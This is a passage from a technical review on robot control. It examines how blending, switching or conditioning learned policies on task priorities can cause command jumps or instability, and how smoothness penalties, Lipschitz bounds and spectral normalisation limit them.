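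Obstacles cause a similar problem. Suppose a robot drives towards a pillar at 1 metre per second. To pass it, policy A adds a leftward speed of 0.5 metres per second and policy B adds the same speed rightward. The average of the two policies drives straight into the pillar. Switching from one policy to the other avoids the average, but the sideways speed jumps by 1 metre per second. The robot could change sides continuously and safely by first slowing to a stop, but neither policy commands this.

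A single policy can produce the same conflict. Many robot policies output a chunk of future actions at a time, and the next chunk may follow a different plan. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) gives the example of one chunk that passes above an obstacle and another that passes below it. Jumping between them requires an extreme acceleration, while averaging them produces poor actions. In 12 simulated tasks, averaging performed poorly even when the network responded without delay. On a real two-armed robot with an added delay of 100 or 200 milliseconds, it caused oscillations strong enough to trigger the robot's protective stop.

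Their own method, real-time chunking, keeps the actions the robot will execute while the network is computing. It then generates the rest of the new chunk to fit them, giving the old plan less and less weight. Its performance did not drop with the added delays. But the kept actions follow the old plan, and at the longest delay they lasted about 16 steps, or 0.32 seconds. If the priorities changed during that time, the robot would not respond until those actions had finished.

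*Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) points out that real-time chunking also adds computing time, and avoids this by moving the adaptation into training. The review *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) still lists discontinuities between chunks as a drawback of the approach.

Even when every command in a blend is acceptable, the closed loop may be unstable. Let x be a joint's distance from its target, and suppose a controller sets the rate of change of its acceleration:

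x⃛ = −pẍ − qẋ − rx.

A transition between two stable sets of gains can pass through an unstable set. With positive gains (p, q, r), the joint settles at its target exactly when pq > r. The gains (1, 1, 0.5) meet this condition, because 1 > 0.5, and so do (5, 5, 24), because 25 > 24. Their average, (3, 3, 12.25), does not, because 9 < 12.25, and the joint oscillates with growing swings. A robot that passes through this average quickly may be unharmed, but staying there will harm it.

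### Priorities as an input

A designer can also train one network, π(x, w), that takes the task weights w as an input. *PROMO* (Mousa, Rachman and colleagues, 2026) trained such a policy for the four-legged Unitree Go2, with weights for following speed commands, keeping the body steady and saving energy. *AMOR* (Alegre, Serifi and colleagues, 2025) used seven weights for a two-legged robot that imitates recorded motions. Others have applied the idea to a humanoid that balances following commands against yielding to external forces (2025) and to a four-legged robot carrying a loose stack of objects (2026).

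If the network is continuous, changing the weights w gradually changes the command gradually. A sudden change can still make the command jump by up to L_w times the distance w moves, where L_w is the network's greatest slope with respect to the weights. If L_w = 4 and the weights move by 0.7 at once, the command can jump by up to 2.8. Spread evenly over one second at 50 commands per second, the same change contributes at most 0.056 per step. Mousa and colleagues' training includes a small term that counteracts this smoothness by rewarding the network for giving different actions for different weights, so that the weights affect its output.

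The weights express soft priority. In *PROMO*, training weights ranged from 0.1 to 0.8, so no task outweighed another by more than 8 to 1. Performance on a task can also get worse while its own weight stays constant. In two of the settings tested on the real robot, body steadiness had a weight of 0.1, while the weight of 0.8 went either to saving energy or to following commands. Over five trials on the same recorded route, the robot's largest tilt averaged 0.187 radians when saving energy had the higher weight and 0.281 radians, 50 per cent more, when following commands did. A task with a weight of 0.8 might be affected less.

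Mousa and colleagues kept the weights fixed within each run, both in training and in testing. Across 100 sets of weights in simulation, the robot fell in an average of 7.5 per cent of runs, mostly when the weights were near their extremes. These tests do not show what happens when the weights change as the robot moves.

Alegre and colleagues also kept the weights constant during each training episode, but changed them while the robot was running. To perform a double pirouette, the real robot needed a high weight on matching velocities at the start, to build up enough spin, and a higher weight on smoothness at the end. In simulation, a second network that chose the weights 50 times a second reduced the average joint error from 10.02° to 9.55°. They did not measure jumps in the command or prove stability when the weights change. As with switching, a policy that is stable for every fixed set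 of weights can still be unstable when the weights vary.

### What smoothness training bounds

The simplest way to make a learned policy smooth is to add a penalty to its reward proportional to (aₜ − aₜ₋₁)², the squared change in the action from one step to the next. Such penalties encourage smoothness but do not limit the size of any single jump. In *PROMO*, the penalty has a coefficient of 0.01, while perfect tracking gives a reward of 2.25 per step. With equal task weights, the penalty for a jump of 1 in one joint's action is less than half a per cent of the reward for one step of perfect tracking.

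The penalty there is also part of the energy-saving objective, so an operator who raises the tracking weight and lowers the energy-saving weight also reduces the penalty for jumps. On the recorded route, the real robot's actions changed 2.2 times as fast with the tracking-heavy weights as with the energy-saving ones.

Researchers have since tried to limit the network's slope directly. *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) cites work on regularising policies for smoothness by Mysore and colleagues from 2021, and work on Lipschitz-constrained humanoid policies by Chen and colleagues from 2025. A Lipschitz-constrained policy satisfies

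‖π(x) − π(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖

for all inputs x and y, so its slope never exceeds L. Chen and colleagues encourage this by penalising the gradient of the policy's log-probabilities with respect to the input. *DAMP* (2026) uses the same kind of penalty for a walking humanoid, averaged over states recorded during training. As with the training loss, a low average proves no bound that holds in every state.

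Spectral normalisation bounds how much a network can stretch the difference between two inputs. In *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Shin, Cha and colleagues (2025) divide each layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value, which is the most the matrix can stretch any vector. If three layers can stretch a difference by factors of 3, 2 and 4, the network can stretch it by at most 24. After normalisation, each factor is 1, and so is the bound for the whole network, provided the activation functions don't stretch differences. Multiplying the last layer by λ then sets the bound to λ.

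This guarantee holds by construction, but it is exact only if the singular values are exact, and Shin and colleagues estimate them with a fast approximation. The bound also applies only to the policy's average action. For the random actions used in training, they derive an approximate bound on the log-probability gradient, meant to hold for about 95 per cent of samples. They report that the method stabilised a real 100-kilogram humanoid about as well as the gradient penalty did and needed less memory.

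A Lipschitz bound limits how sharply a policy responds to a change of priorities if the priority weights are an input to the network. If each set of priorities has its own network, the networks can each satisfy the bound and still differ by any amount in the same state. The bound also does not rank the tasks. A policy that always turns the forearm at 3 instead of 1 has a slope of zero, so it satisfies any Lipschitz bound. *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) notes that earlier humanoid work typically used one bound for all directions. Such a bound restricts the response of the most important task as much as any other.

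### Why a smooth policy reacts late

When priorities change, a strict law can move to the new command in one step. A policy trained with a smoothness penalty takes longer. Suppose a hand is moving at 1 metre per second and a higher task suddenly requires it to stop. Let eₜ be the difference between the commanded and required velocities, and suppose the policy minimises the sum of

eₜ² + c(eₜ − eₜ₋₁)²

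over all future steps. The best response keeps a fixed fraction ρ of the error at each step, where ρ + 1/ρ = 2 + 1/c. For c = 20, ρ is 0.8. At 50 steps per second, 11 per cent of the old velocity is left after 0.2 seconds, and the hand travels 8 centimetres before it stops.

When a change in priority is predictable, the policy can start responding early. For example, a network that receives the distance to an obstacle can begin to withdraw the hand before avoidance takes priority, but the hand then leaves its target while reaching still has priority. A network with a bounded slope needs a minimum distance to complete the change, so it has to start early, finish late or do some of both. For collision avoidance, a designer can train the policy to finish the change before avoidance takes priority, so that only the reaching task has any error from the transition.
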